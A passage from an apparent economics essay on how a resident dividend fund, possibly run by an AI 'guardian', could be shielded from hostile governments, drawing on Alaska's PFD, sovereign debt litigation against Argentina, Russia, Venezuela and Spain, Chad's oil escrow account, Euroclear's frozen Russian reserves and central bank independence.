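In 2026, Alaska's legislature approved less than a third of the dividend that the formula implied. KTOO, a public radio station in Juneau, reported in April that the formula implied about $3,800 per person. That would have cost $2.4bn, in a state whose unrestricted budget is usually $6bn or $7bn. A committee of the state House voted to pay it, but the plan needed $1.4bn from a savings reserve that lawmakers can open only with a three-quarters vote in both chambers. The legislature instead set the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), a Newsroom America report. For nearly 600,000 people, that comes to roughly $700m, about $1.7bn less than the formula would have required.

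Alaska's dividend is a fair test of Levinson's idea that a program creates its own defenders, since almost every Alaskan voter receives it. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he campaigned on paying the dividend in full, and he was still in office when the $1,000 payment went out. The defenders have probably kept the dividend from disappearing, but they haven't restored the formula.

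### Why the principal survived

The fund's principal remained intact throughout, partly because spending it would take a constitutional amendment, while cutting the dividend takes only a veto or a smaller appropriation. The principal also stays invested when politicians can't agree what to do with it, whereas a disagreement over the dividend leaves it unpaid, because each payment needs a fresh decision. Walker needed only a minority of legislators to sustain his 2016 veto, and they never had to vote on it.

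The government also had less to gain from the principal. It could already spend the earnings on schools and roads, and the fund would produce more earnings the next year. Alaska diverted the payments and left the fund alone, as the earlier arithmetic would lead us to expect of a secure government. A fund can therefore be strongly protected while its dividend is badly protected. Protecting the fund may even make the dividend a more tempting target, since it is the part of the money that politicians can reach.

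Norway and Kuwait have kept very large funds for decades, and both funds look safe mostly for reasons outside the laws that govern them. Norway's central bank manages the oil fund for the finance ministry, and the government can withdraw money only for the national budget, with parliament's approval. A guideline limits spending to about 3 percent of the fund's value a year over time, but it is a political agreement that an ordinary majority could drop. The major parties have broadly kept to it because each expects to govern again and voters tend to punish waste.

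Kuwait's law of 1976 went further by setting aside a tenth of state revenue every year for future generations and prohibiting withdrawals. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the government nevertheless spent a large part of its foreign investments on the war and reconstruction, and in 2020 parliament ended the compulsory contributions in years of budget deficit. The fund recovered from the war because the ruling family returned to power and went on saving. Di Bonaventura Altuve classes Norway as a full democracy and Kuwait as a consolidated autocracy, and argues that their savings are protected because both countries are stable. Neither fund owes residents a regular dividend, so neither is evidence that a government will keep paying one.

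### What an AI manager could prevent

An AI running any of these funds under the same laws could have refused transfers that lacked legal authority, published every order within minutes of receiving it, and turned down a minister's friend who wanted a loan. It would also have been hard to bribe. In a country where officials quietly steal from the fund, this might save a lot of money.

An AI in charge of these funds couldn't have stopped the cases above. The Irish government waited for its Act before it moved the money, so a manager that checked every order against the law would have found nothing to refuse. In Alaska, the AI would have had lawful authority to transfer $695.65m in 2016, but not the other $666m. If it had sent the full amount anyway, the money would have gone to an account at the state treasury, which the governor's officials ran. In Venezuela, the president could rewrite the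 fund's rules himself.

Founders could improve on Alaska's law by putting the dividend itself in the constitution and having the manager pay it directly to residents every month, without an appropriation or the possibility of a veto. The payments would then continue if the legislature could not agree, and a government that wanted to stop them would have to win a constitutional amendment or openly break the law. This would probably have saved the Alaskan dividend in 2016, and it may be the most useful protection available in a country whose governments usually obey their courts.

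The AI manager has very little power to stop a government that is willing to break the law. It controls the assets only as long as the country's banks, share registries and courts recognise its signature. The government can order the banks to stop recognising it and appoint a new manager the same day.

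## Creditors who try to seize a state's assets

Banks and courts in other countries don't have to follow the government's orders. The founders could therefore turn the dividend into a debt that the state owes under foreign law. The guardian could then collect it like any other creditor, by suing abroad and seizing what the state owns there. Banks, hedge funds and expropriated investors have been trying to collect from unwilling governments this way for decades.

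### Immunity from suit and immunity from seizure

Sovereign immunity gives a state two separate protections in foreign courts. Immunity from suit prevents a court from hearing a claim, and immunity from seizure protects the state's property even after it has lost a case. *Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) describes how states long enjoyed absolute immunity from suit. Unpaid lenders could only accept what the state offered or ask their own governments for help, and those governments occasionally sent gunboats. The United States abandoned absolute immunity in its Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, and Britain passed a similar law in 1978.

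Under 28 USC 1605, a US court can hear a claim against a foreign state if the state has waived its immunity, or if the claim is based on a commercial activity with a link to the United States. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a government that sells bonds on international markets is engaged in commerce, and since then creditors have won judgments fairly easily. A state can withdraw a waiver only on the waiver's own terms, so it can't escape a suit as easily as the US government could in the gold-clause cases.

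Seizing a state's assets is much harder. A state's property in the United States is immune by default, and the main exception in *28 USC 1610* covers only property that the state uses for a commercial activity there. The creditor also needs a ground such as a waiver, or proof that the state used the property for the activity behind the claim. A cargo of oil for sale might qualify, but an embassy building wouldn't. Schumacher and colleagues note that Britain, France and Germany have similar limits.

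A dividend for residents fits these rules badly. A foreign judge could easily regard it as a social benefit, which is a governmental matter rather than a commercial one, and refuse to hear the case. The founders could reduce this risk by writing the promise as a bond under New York or English law, with an express waiver of both immunities, and having a foreign trust company hold it for the residents. The guardian would then start with roughly the same legal position as a hedge fund that holds the state's bonds.

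### From a ruling to money

A creditor who wants to collect from a state usually has to take five steps:

1. Win a judgment from a court, or an award from an arbitral tribunal, a panel that both sides have agreed may decide the dispute.
2. Persuade a court to recognise the ruling in each country where the state has property.
3. Find the property, often by getting a court to order banks and companies to disclose their dealings with the state.
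4. Show that the property belongs to the state itself, and not to a separate company or agency, and that immunity doesn't protect it.
5. Have the court sell the property, or order somebody who owes the state money to pay the creditor instead.

Two treaties make the second step easier for arbitral awards. The New York Convention requires courts in its member countries to enforce foreign awards, with a few exceptions, such as awards that offend the country's public policy. The treaty that created ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, goes further by requiring member states to treat ICSID awards like judgments of their own courts. Only an ICSID committee can annul one. But ICSID hears claims by foreign investors, so residents couldn't use it against their own government. Neither treaty removes the immunity from seizure in the fourth step, which is where most creditors get stuck.

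### NML Capital and Argentina

Argentina stopped paying its foreign bonds after its financial crisis of 2001. In 2005 it offered creditors new bonds that imposed a loss of about 75 percent, and most of them accepted. Those who refused were known as holdouts. One holdout was NML Capital, a subsidiary of the hedge fund Elliott. Such funds buy defaulted debt cheaply and sue for its full value. NML's claims came to more than $600m before interest.

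The holdouts won judgments and then looked for property to seize. The targets that Schumacher and colleagues list from these years include central bank assets, social security funds held in the United States and Argentine dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe. Courts eventually rejected most of these attempts. The best-known target was the *Libertad*, a training ship of Argentina's navy. A court in Ghana held the frigate in port at NML's request in October 2012. An international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it that December because warships are immune from seizure.

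NML succeeded in another way, by using the *pari passu* clause in Argentina's old bonds, which promised to rank them equally with its other debts. Elliott had already used such a clause against Peru in 2000 to block an interest payment to other bondholders, and Peru paid Elliott about $58m to avoid defaulting on all its restructured bonds. In December 2011 a federal court in New York held that Argentina had to treat NML's bonds equally. A few months later the court barred Argentina from paying the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid the holdouts at the same rate.

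"The same rate" meant the same share of what was due. If Argentina owed $100m of interest on the new bonds and paid all of it, it would also have to pay the holdouts 100 percent of what was due to them. The old bonds had already fallen due in full, so paying even a small interest bill in full on the new bonds would oblige Argentina to pay the holdouts everything it owed them.

The order also bound anybody involved in "preparing, processing, or facilitating any payment" on the new bonds. Argentina wanted to pay, but it paid through Bank of New York Mellon, which had to obey a New York judge. When the Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014, the government had to choose between paying the holdouts and paying nobody. It defaulted on the new bonds in July. In March 2015 the court extended its order to dollar bonds under Argentine law. A planned $2bn bond sale in London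 had already collapsed after the judge ordered Deutsche Bank and JP Morgan to appear before him.

The default lasted until 2016, when Mauricio Macri's newly elected government settled with the holdouts. Argentina paid them more than $10bn, including a lot of accrued and penalty interest. Within weeks it sold $16.5bn of new bonds abroad, its first international issue since 2001.

The holdouts had spent years trying to seize ships and bank accounts, but Argentina settled because of their control over a payment that passed through New York. In the binding condition, L now included a default on all the new bonds and exclusion from foreign borrowing, as well as the value of what the holdouts could seize. Schumacher and colleagues describe an even more lopsided case in the Republic of Congo, where creditors with claims of less than $500m blocked the country's oil exports for years. Still, the Argentine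 government that first faced the injunction preferred to default, and the holdouts had to wait for voters to choose another government.

### What lawsuits do to borrowing

The same study provides the most thorough evidence on how often creditors sue. Schumacher and colleagues searched court records for lawsuits that banks, funds and other institutions brought in the United States and Britain against governments in default between 1976 and 2010. Counting each pair of creditor and debtor once, they found 158 cases against 34 states, 50 of them against Argentina. About 5 percent of debt restructurings led to lawsuits in the 1980s, and 30 to 50 percent did after 2000. The average case lasted 4.6 years in the 1990s and more than 7.8 years in the 2000s. Creditors settled 85 of the cases out of court, usually on terms that neither side disclosed. Courts rejected only 14 claims outright, but court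 records show full payment in only 10 cases.

The lawsuits appear to have damaged governments' access to foreign lenders. In normal times, the developing countries in the study sold bonds abroad in about 14 percent of years. They did so in only 2 of the 140 observations in which creditors were trying to seize a government's assets. Between 2000 and 2010, no government sold a bond abroad in a year when it faced a creditor's lawsuit.

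A government in default would have trouble borrowing even if no creditor tried to seize its assets. To separate the effect of seizure attempts from that of default, Schumacher and colleagues compared each country with itself over time and controlled for default, debt, growth and political risk. Seizure attempts were still associated with a 24-percentage-point drop in the government's chance of borrowing abroad. Private companies in the same countries had no such drop, which makes it less likely that lenders were avoiding the whole country.

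The estimate falls to 16 points, and becomes less certain, if Argentina, Brazil and Peru are left out. Creditors also choose whom to sue, and *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2015) found that they were more likely to sue when a government had imposed heavy losses and when its economy was open. But in some cases a court order visibly stopped a bond sale, which makes it hard to believe that the whole effect is a coincidence.

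Governments that lost access to foreign lenders borrowed at home instead. The 2018 study estimates that the domestic share of their bond issues rose from 20 to 85 percent in years when creditors were trying to seize assets. A lawsuit therefore hurts most when a government has no good way to borrow at home. Venezuela kept paying its bondholders on time until mid-2017 while its people lacked food and basic medicine, reportedly because it feared that creditors would seize its oil shipments and foreign assets. The government put foreign creditors who could seize its assets ahead of its residents, and a guardian would be trying to get that priority for the residents.

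### Amounts won and amounts collected

Argentina's holdouts did unusually well. Four other disputes, as they stood in November 2026, had produced large rulings and very little money.

| Claim | Amount won | Collected |
|---|---|---|
| Holdouts against Argentina | Settlement of over $10bn | Over $10bn, in 2016 |
| Yukos shareholders against Russia | $50bn in 2014, now over $65bn with interest | About $1.9m |
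| Crystallex against Venezuela | $1.2bn | Nothing yet from the sale of Citgo |
| YPF shareholders against Argentina | $16.1bn in 2023 | No judgment left to collect |
| Renewable-energy investors against Spain | €1.75bn, about €2.3bn with interest and costs | 27 awards unpaid, with about €840m frozen in Belgium in May |

Russia broke up the oil company Yukos in the mid-2000s, and a tribunal in The Hague later ordered Russia to compensate three former shareholders. According to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026), they have recovered $1.9m, mostly from the sale of vodka trademarks. That is about three cents for every thousand dollars owed, even though Western governments have frozen far larger Russian reserves.

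The shareholders have won favourable rulings, but enforcing the awards has been slow. The Dutch Supreme Court dismissed Russia's challenge to the awards in October 2025. In March 2026 a London judge rejected Russia's corruption defence, remarking that the New York Convention's rules protect "sinners, no less than … saints", as Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* reports. But the English courts had earlier paused the case for eight years to await the Dutch outcome, according to WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026). Russia then appealed, and in October the Court of Appeal ordered it to provide nearly £1m in security because of a "real risk" that it wouldn't pay if it lost, as Simson (2026) reports in *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. A Washington court paused the American case the following month.

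Crystallex, a Canadian mining company whose mine Venezuela expropriated in 2011, went after Citgo, a large Houston-based refiner that Venezuela's state oil company owns through a holding company. A state's creditors can't normally seize the property of a state company. Diario Las Américas' *¿Venezuela está a punto de perder a CITGO en los tribunales* explains that an American court allowed it because Venezuelan governments had used the oil company so freely for their own purposes that it was the state's "alter ego". In late 2025 a Delaware judge approved the sale of Citgo's parent company to an affiliate of Elliott for $5.9bn. That is less than a third of the claims, which Parraga's *Le Venezuela demande à la cour d'appel américaine d'annuler l'ordre de vente* puts at up to $19bn.

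A year later, the sale still hadn't gone through. Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) describes two remaining obstacles, an appeal and a missing licence from the US Treasury, which enforces sanctions on Venezuela. The appeal may well fail, since the judges sounded sceptical of it in October. Whether to grant the licence is a political decision. American forces removed President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and Washington now recognises his former vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, as Venezuela's legitimate authority, so it has more reason than before to consider what the new government wants.

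The YPF case began when Argentina nationalised the oil company in 2012. Judge Loretta Preska awarded the former shareholders $16.1bn and later ordered Argentina to hand over its 51 percent stake in YPF. The US Justice Department opposed the handover, warning that foreign courts could do the same to American property, according to Mint's *Big win for Argentina*. In March 2026 an appeals court reversed the award by two votes to one. The majority acknowledged Argentina's "knowing and flagrant violation" of its promises to investors, but held that Argentine law wouldn't have allowed the claim. John Perry received a similar ruling on his gold bond in 1935. Preska voided her judgment on 19 October, according to The Rio Times' *YPF Oil Group Case Closed, US$16.1B Voided* (2026). The investors' only remaining option in this case is a petition to the Supreme Court.

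Spain should be easier to collect from than Russia, because it is a stable democracy with plenty of property abroad. It cut the subsidies it had promised to renewable-energy investors and then lost a series of arbitrations. Libertad Digital's *Tres casos de las renovables siguen pendientes de sentencia* (2026) breaks down the debt. Spain says EU law forbids it to pay because the compensation would be illegal state aid, and the European Commission supports that position.

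The creditors have increasingly gone after payments, as NML did. La Región's *Bélgica eleva los embargos a España por el recorte a las renovables* (2026) reports their lawyers' claim that Belgian courts had frozen about €840m that Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, was due to pay Spain's state air-navigation company. The Spanish government said it had deposited money with the court so that the payments could resume, without conceding that it owed anything. In October a Belgian court overturned a decision that would have required Spain to pay investors almost €76m, according to LB.ua's *Іспанія перемогла у суді міжнародних інвесторів у справі про скасовані субсидії* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Politico. In the United States, investors demanded records from hotels and other businesses dealing with Spain's football team at the 2026 World Cup. They got little from this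 because an American court found that the football federation controls its own budget, according to Economía Digital's *Guerra judicial por las renovables* (2026). The German energy company E.ON told a Washington court in November that Spain had paid nothing on the company's €314.4m award, as Rothauser (2026) reports in *E.ON Seeks To Enforce €314M Award Against Spain*.

### The guardian as a creditor

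An AI would have some advantages over a hedge fund. It could file claims in dozens of countries at once, trace payments continuously and keep going for decades with no investors asking for their money back. But it couldn't make judges work faster, and the residents couldn't wait as long as it could. Argentina's holdouts waited about fourteen years, which a fund can survive if the return is high enough. People whose only income is a monthly dividend need another source of money within weeks if it stops.

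Delay also weakens the threat. Cases in the 2000s lasted 7.8 years on average. If the penalty arrives after that long, the secure government (δ = 0.95) discounts the loss to 67 percent of its full value, and the insecure one (δ = 0.70) discounts it to about 6 percent.

The property a guardian could seize is also worth much less than the dividends a government could withhold. Suppose the country that owes its residents $100bn a year has $60bn of commercial property abroad. Even if the guardian could seize all of it on the first day, the proceeds would cover only about seven months of dividends. A government that diverted the payments for a four-year term would still be $340bn ahead after losing the property.

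The guardian would do better to copy NML. The founders could put a clause in every bond that the state sells abroad, forbidding any payment to bondholders while the dividend is overdue. A government that stopped the dividend would have to default on its foreign debt too. Lenders would presumably charge more for such bonds. A hostile government could leave the clause out of new bonds, much as many governments rewrote their bond contracts after the Argentine case to weaken the position of holdouts, but the clause would remain in bonds already sold.

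Even a well-drafted claim would depend on the goodwill of the country whose courts enforce it. In the 1980s the US government pressed a bank that had beaten Costa Rica in court to settle on the same terms as other lenders. The UN Security Council shielded Iraq's assets from creditors after 2003, and in 2010 Britain banned creditor lawsuits against poor countries that were receiving debt relief. The US government might well prefer good relations with the hostile government to the rights of its residents, especially if an AI asked an American judge to cut that government off from the dollar.

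A creditor has little power over a state that keeps no assets abroad. A government that planned to stop the dividend could first sell its foreign property, repay its foreign bonds and arrange to borrow at home. This would be expensive for a country that relies on imported chips or fuel, because it would still have to make payments abroad, which the guardian might block. It might cost very little for a country that can produce most of what it needs with its own machines. The guardian could sue only after the first missed payment, so the government could take as long as it wanted to prepare.

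## Assets held abroad by an outside custodian

A creditor who wins in court still has to find the state's property and take it. If a foreign bank has held the property from the start, the government has to sue instead, and the delays that wear creditors down help the residents. The founders could arrange this while they are still in power by moving the dividend fund to a custodian abroad that takes instructions from the guardian.

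### Who owns the fund and who can move it

The fund's safety depends first on who legally owns it. If the state owns the fund and merely keeps it in London, a hostile government can ask for it back as the state's lawful representative. The founders could instead give the fund to a trust, in which a trustee owns the assets but must use them for named beneficiaries, here the residents. They would have to make the gift irrevocable, or the next government could undo it.

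An asset's location matters as well as who holds title to it. A foreign trust can own a power station in the home country, but the police there can still enter the station. Shares and bonds are mostly entries in a register, so in practice they are located wherever a court can give orders to whoever keeps the register. But a share in a home company is exposed even if a bank in Brussels holds it, because the home government can nationalise the company.

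The governing law decides which country's rules settle a dispute. If that is English trust law, the home parliament can't amend it the way it could repeal its own statutes. The custody contract names the people whose orders the custodian must follow. But the custodian is a company in the host state, where the assets are held, so it must obey that state's courts and sanctions whatever the contract says.

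### Chad's oil account in London

The nearest precedent is an account at Citibank in London that held Chad's oil revenue. Chad is poor and landlocked, so its oil had to reach the sea through a pipeline across Cameroon. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), a review by the World Bank's own evaluators, ExxonMobil and its partners would go ahead only if an international development lender took part. The World Bank agreed, and Chad adopted a law in 1999 on how it would spend the money. The law and the loan agreements set up the following route:

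1. The oil companies paid Chad's royalties and dividends into the London account. This was an escrow account, from which the bank could release money only on agreed conditions.
2. Repayments on Chad's loans from the World Bank and the European Investment Bank came out first.
3. A tenth of the royalties and dividends went into a Future Generations Fund, also held abroad, for the years after the oil ran out.
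4. The rest went to commercial banks in Chad. The government had to spend most of it on "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads, and a committee that included civil society representatives had to approve the spending.

After loan repayments, every $100m of royalties was supposed to provide $10m for future generations, $72m for the priority sectors, $4.5m for the oil region and $13.5m for the general budget. Income taxes on the oil companies went straight to the government.

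Oil began to flow in 2003, and prices soon rose to several times the $14 to $15 a barrel planners had assumed. The government couldn't prepare projects fast enough to use the money, so cash piled up abroad while rebels threatened President Idriss Déby. In December 2005 Chad's parliament amended the law to abolish the Future Generations Fund, double the general budget's share to 30 percent and add security to the priority sectors. Déby gave final approval in January 2006, as BBC News' *World Bank shuts Chad oil account* (2006) reports.

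The World Bank responded that month by suspending $124m of loans, which under the loan agreements also blocked transfers from the London account to Chad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles* puts the frozen balance at $125m. Chad's parliament asked the government to close the account, according to Pambazuka News' *Assembly urges tough stance in World Bank row* (2006). The government instead pressed the oil companies, telling them to pay it directly or face suspension of their operations, according to the International Crisis Group's *Oil in Chad* (2010). In April it threatened to halt oil production unless the World Bank released the royalties or the companies paid at least $100m, according to Reuters' *US envoy Donald Yamamoto arrives in Chad amid doubts over oil deal* (2006).

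The World Bank gave way on most points. Under an interim deal on 27 April, it agreed to release the frozen money in three monthly instalments and to let Chad spend 30 percent of its direct oil revenue without supervision. It also accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund. In return, Chad promised in July to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on the priority sectors, but in 2007 it spent about 58 percent.

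In February 2008 rebels reached the gates of Déby's palace. After his troops drove them back, Déby used emergency powers to let himself approve the budget by decree, bypassing the oversight committee. The World Bank suspended its lending again, but this time it couldn't freeze the oil money, because the 2006 agreement had reclassified most of the revenue so that it passed to Chad automatically (Arbogast, *Project Financing & Political Risk Mitigation*, 2009). In September 2008 Chad repaid its remaining $65.7m of pipeline-related loans early and the World Bank withdrew. The evaluators say that the World Bank asked for the repayment, while the International Crisis Group says that Chad offered it. The repayment equalled about 12 days of the government's revenue, which was over $2bn that year.

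### Why control of Chad's cash didn't last

The freeze worked. Citibank withheld Chad's money from its government, and Déby had to negotiate to get it back. Withdrawals from the escrow account needed an outsider's consent, unlike those from the Future Generations Fund, which also held Chad's money abroad. The World Bank had said in its public explanation of the scheme, *Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development and Pipeline Project*, that the fund's money would be "held in trust". But the trust was only a provision of Chadian law, and Arbogast notes that the World Bank had no power to stop the government from bringing the money home. When parliament abolished the fund, the government took the $36m in it.

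The escrow account was weak because it depended on new deposits from oil fields inside Chad. The evaluators record in a footnote that the oil companies stopped paying into it for a time at the government's request, after the lenders had granted a waiver. One interviewee told them the lockbox had turned out to be "made of tissue paper". The International Crisis Group calls the companies the weak link in the arrangement. They had wells and staff in Chad, and the group says they also feared losing future concessions to Chinese competitors.

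The World Bank's leverage had also shrunk. *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters, 2007) explains the renegotiation with a theory first applied to foreign investors, who have the most bargaining power before they build anything and lose it once they have invested. After the pipeline opened, Chad had oil income and needed development loans much less. Oil revenue also bought military equipment, which *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012) credits in no small part for Déby's survival of the rebel attacks of 2006 and 2008.

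By 2008 the World Bank was also less willing to fight. Arbogast writes that senior staff persuaded its new president, Robert Zoellick, that defending the arrangement was damaging the Bank's reputation and distracting it from other work. In the binding condition, the Bank's L had shrunk because Chad no longer needed its loans, and p had fallen because the Bank's leaders were tired of the dispute.

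The evaluators conclude that no other design would have met the programme's goals without a committed government, but they also find that Chad spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the World Bank. Arbogast, a former treasurer of Exxon's chemicals business, is more optimistic. He thinks a better contract could have kept more of the money offshore and treated the account as a commercial matter, making it harder for Chad to claim a sovereign right to the cash. This might have prolonged the standoff, but the government could still have threatened the oil companies.

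A dividend fund that owned foreign assets outright could avoid this problem. The $2.5tn fund in the running example holds 25 years of dividends, while Chad's account held less than a year's oil revenue. If the fund relied instead on yearly contributions from home, such as a tax on automated factories, a hostile government could stop them as easily as Chad redirected its royalties.

### Russia's reserves in Belgium

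Russia's immobilised central bank reserves show that a custodian can withhold far larger sums from a far stronger state. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions with the reserves held in its member states. By far the largest share was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities and settles trades for banks and central banks. At the end of September 2026, Euroclear held €204bn of sanctioned Russian assets, a large part of them central bank reserves, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

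The ban originally belonged to a set of sanctions that the EU's governments had to renew unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025 they moved the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, an emergency economic power that needs only a qualified majority. The assets are now immobilised indefinitely.

Russia still owns its assets at Euroclear. When the bonds among them mature or pay interest, Euroclear holds the cash and invests it. These investments earned €3.6bn in the first nine months of 2026, and Euroclear set aside €2.4bn of that for a special EU levy. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts total payments to the EU since July 2024 at €8bn, which the EU uses to support Ukraine.

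Ukrainian politicians would like to use the assets themselves. EU officials told the Kyiv Independent in October that this was the European Commission's least desired option. Part of the reason is the risk to the custodian, Euroclear. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) reports that the frozen assets make up €204bn of its €244bn balance sheet. Euroclear's chief executive warned in November that transferring them could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026).

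Russia has had more success in its own courts than in Belgium's. In May 2026 a Moscow court awarded Russia's central bank about €200.1bn in damages against Euroclear, and another Russian court rejected the company's latest appeal in October. But the bank can collect only from property that Russian courts can reach or that foreign courts will hand over. In Brussels it has had to ask a court to send a bailiff for documents that might show coordination between Euroclear and the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). A guardian would be safer with a custodian that has no branches or investments in the home country, because a hostile government would then have nothing to seize in revenge.

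### Dependence on the host state

In Russia's case, the host authorities froze the assets and, for their own reasons, gave part of the proceeds to Ukraine. A host of the dividend fund might likewise freeze it in a dispute with the hostile government, and both that government and the residents would then lose their income.

Even a host that took only profits from a frozen fund, as the EU has done, could eventually take much of the income that paid the dividend. As the fund's bonds matured, more and more of it would turn into cash for the custodian to invest. The host could take the earnings on that cash and still truthfully say that it had not confiscated the fund.

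In ordinary times the guardian would need less from the host country than a creditor does, because the host would only have to leave a private trust alone. Countries that make money by holding foreigners' assets have good reason to do that. But the hostile government could offer the host a trade deal, or argue that its predecessors had looted the treasury before leaving office. A judge might accept that argument, because moving most of the national wealth out of the next elected government's control somewhat resembles embezzlement.

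The founders could reduce this risk by spreading the assets over several countries that are unlikely to act together. If three countries each held $500bn and one surrendered its share, the yearly dividend would fall by $20bn, or $2,000 per resident. Euroclear's experience suggests that the founders should also spread the assets over several custodians, so that no custodian would fail if it lost its share.

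### With 60 percent of the fund abroad

The founders couldn't move assets such as farmland, power stations and data centres abroad, and in an automated economy these may be a large part of the country's wealth. Suppose that 60 percent of the $2.5tn fund is abroad and a hostile government seizes the rest. The remaining $1.5tn, still paying out 4 percent a year, would provide $60bn instead of $100bn, or $6,000 instead of $10,000 for each of the 10 million residents.

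Custody abroad reduces the most the government could gain by seizure from $2.5tn to $1tn. That is still a year's GDP, so it would remain a strong temptation.

The guardian could also keep paying the full $10,000 by drawing on the fund's capital. If the foreign assets earned 4 percent a year after inflation, they would last about 23 years. After a four-year term they would still be worth $1.33tn, enough for a permanent dividend of about $5,300 per resident. Unlike a creditor, the guardian could therefore hold out through several governments without delaying payments to residents, if it could get the money to them.

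### Taxing or blocking the payments

The government still controls the place where the residents live. It could tax the payments at 100 percent, order local banks to hand them over, or make residents exchange their foreign money at a bad official rate. It could also leave the payments alone and cut other benefits by the same amount. Chad's offshore arrangement had a similar weakness, because most of the money eventually went to banks in Chad, where, as Arbogast points out, soldiers could have collected it at gunpoint.

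If the government taxed away the whole $60bn from abroad and earned another $40bn a year from the assets it had seized, it would have $100bn a year, the same amount it would have gained by diverting the original dividend. The custodian would have protected the capital, but the residents would have no income.

The guardian could respond by withholding the money. Over four years the unpaid income would grow to about $255bn, or $25,500 per resident. The government would get none of it, but neither would the residents until the dispute ended. A government might reasonably doubt that an AI built to keep the dividend paid would carry out a threat to stop paying it.

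A milder rule would be more believable. The guardian could announce that it would suspend payments whenever taxes took more than a fifth of them. A government that wanted revenue would then do best to tax them at 20 percent, raising $12bn a year and leaving each resident $4,800. The rule wouldn't restrain a government that wanted residents to depend on its favour, since a suspension would serve that purpose as well as a tax. Emigrants could still collect their money in full, but residents at home would need a way to receive it that their government couldn't block.

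## Control of the currency

A guardian that issued the country's money could create the dividend itself instead of waiting for somebody to hand it over. Many countries already leave issuing money to a central bank that ministers can't command. These banks usually promise low inflation, and governments are often tempted to break that promise.

### How a central bank becomes independent

The law usually protects a central bank in four ways. It staggers appointments so that no government can fill the whole board at once. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and a president would normally fill only two seats in four years. The law also protects tenure by allowing dismissal only for serious reasons. It gives the bank a mandate, such as stable prices, that a minister can't change by order. And it restricts lending to the treasury, because a government that can borrow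 newly created money depends less on taxpayers and lenders. The EU's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to lend to governments or to buy bonds directly from them.

Countries combine these protections differently. *Independence and Accountability*, a Bank of England paper written while the ECB was being planned, contrasts Germany's Bundesbank, which was strongly independent and had few duties to explain itself, with New Zealand's central bank. New Zealand granted its bank independence under a formal contract and could dismiss the governor for breaching it. Founders might want such a contract with an AI, but the next government would inherit the power to dismiss it.

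The case for all this protection depends on timing. According to McCallum's *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), looser monetary policy starts to raise output and employment within two or three months, while the extra inflation arrives after a year or two. In the earlier arithmetic, the secure government (δ = 0.95) gives harm two years away 90 percent of the weight it would give the same harm today. The insecure government (δ = 0.70) gives it 49 percent, so it will inflate more.

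Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, worked out how much more than the public an independent central banker should dislike inflation. A simplified version of the argument starts from the idea that output rises above its normal level only if inflation is higher than people expected:

y = π − πᵉ + e

Here y is output relative to normal, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and e is an unforeseen shock, such as a jump in oil prices. The banker would like output to be k above normal and chooses π to minimise (y − k)² + wπ², where w is the banker's dislike of inflation. If people's expectations are right on average, the result is

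π = k/w − e/(1 + w) and y = e × w/(1 + w).

Suppose k is 4 percentage points. A banker with w = 1 produces average inflation of 4 percent and lets half of every shock pass through to output. A tougher banker with w = 4 produces average inflation of 1 percent but lets 80 percent of every shock through. Average output is the same under both, because neither banker can systematically surprise the public. Some extra toughness is therefore worthwhile, but too much leaves the economy badly exposed to shocks, and Rogoff concludes that the ideal w is large but finite.

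Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, gives the example of a country that needs to inflate away part of its debt to prepare for a war, but has a central banker who cares only about prices. A guardian that put payment above everything else (an infinite w) could do similar harm if it refused to cut the dividend by a tenth in the same emergency.

### The evidence on inflation

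Countries with more independent central banks have had lower inflation, at least among rich democracies. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 of these democracies between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation a year, while Italy, Spain and New Zealand averaged over 7 percent. The countries with independent banks didn't grow more slowly.

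The correlation doesn't establish that the laws caused the low inflation. Adam Posen's *Declarations Are Not Enough* traces both the laws and the low inflation to the financial sector, which dislikes inflation and has the political strength to defend a central bank that fights it. Japan's central bank was legally subordinate to the finance ministry until 1998, yet Japanese inflation in the 1980s was among the lowest in the industrial world. In developing countries, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found no clear link between inflation and the central bank's legal independence, but they did find a link between inflation and how often the bank's governor was replaced.

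Cargill (2016), in *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, disputes the conventional view that independent central banks produce better results. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues that independence entrenches neoliberal interests under the pretext of restraining inflation-prone governments. People could make a similar complaint about a guardian, since whoever wrote its instructions would have fixed one use of public money so that voters could not change it.

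If Posen is right, a central bank's charter works best where a powerful group already wants what the charter promises. Residents who live on the dividend would want it to continue, but they would have much less power than German banks and savers had.

### McCallum's objection to delegation

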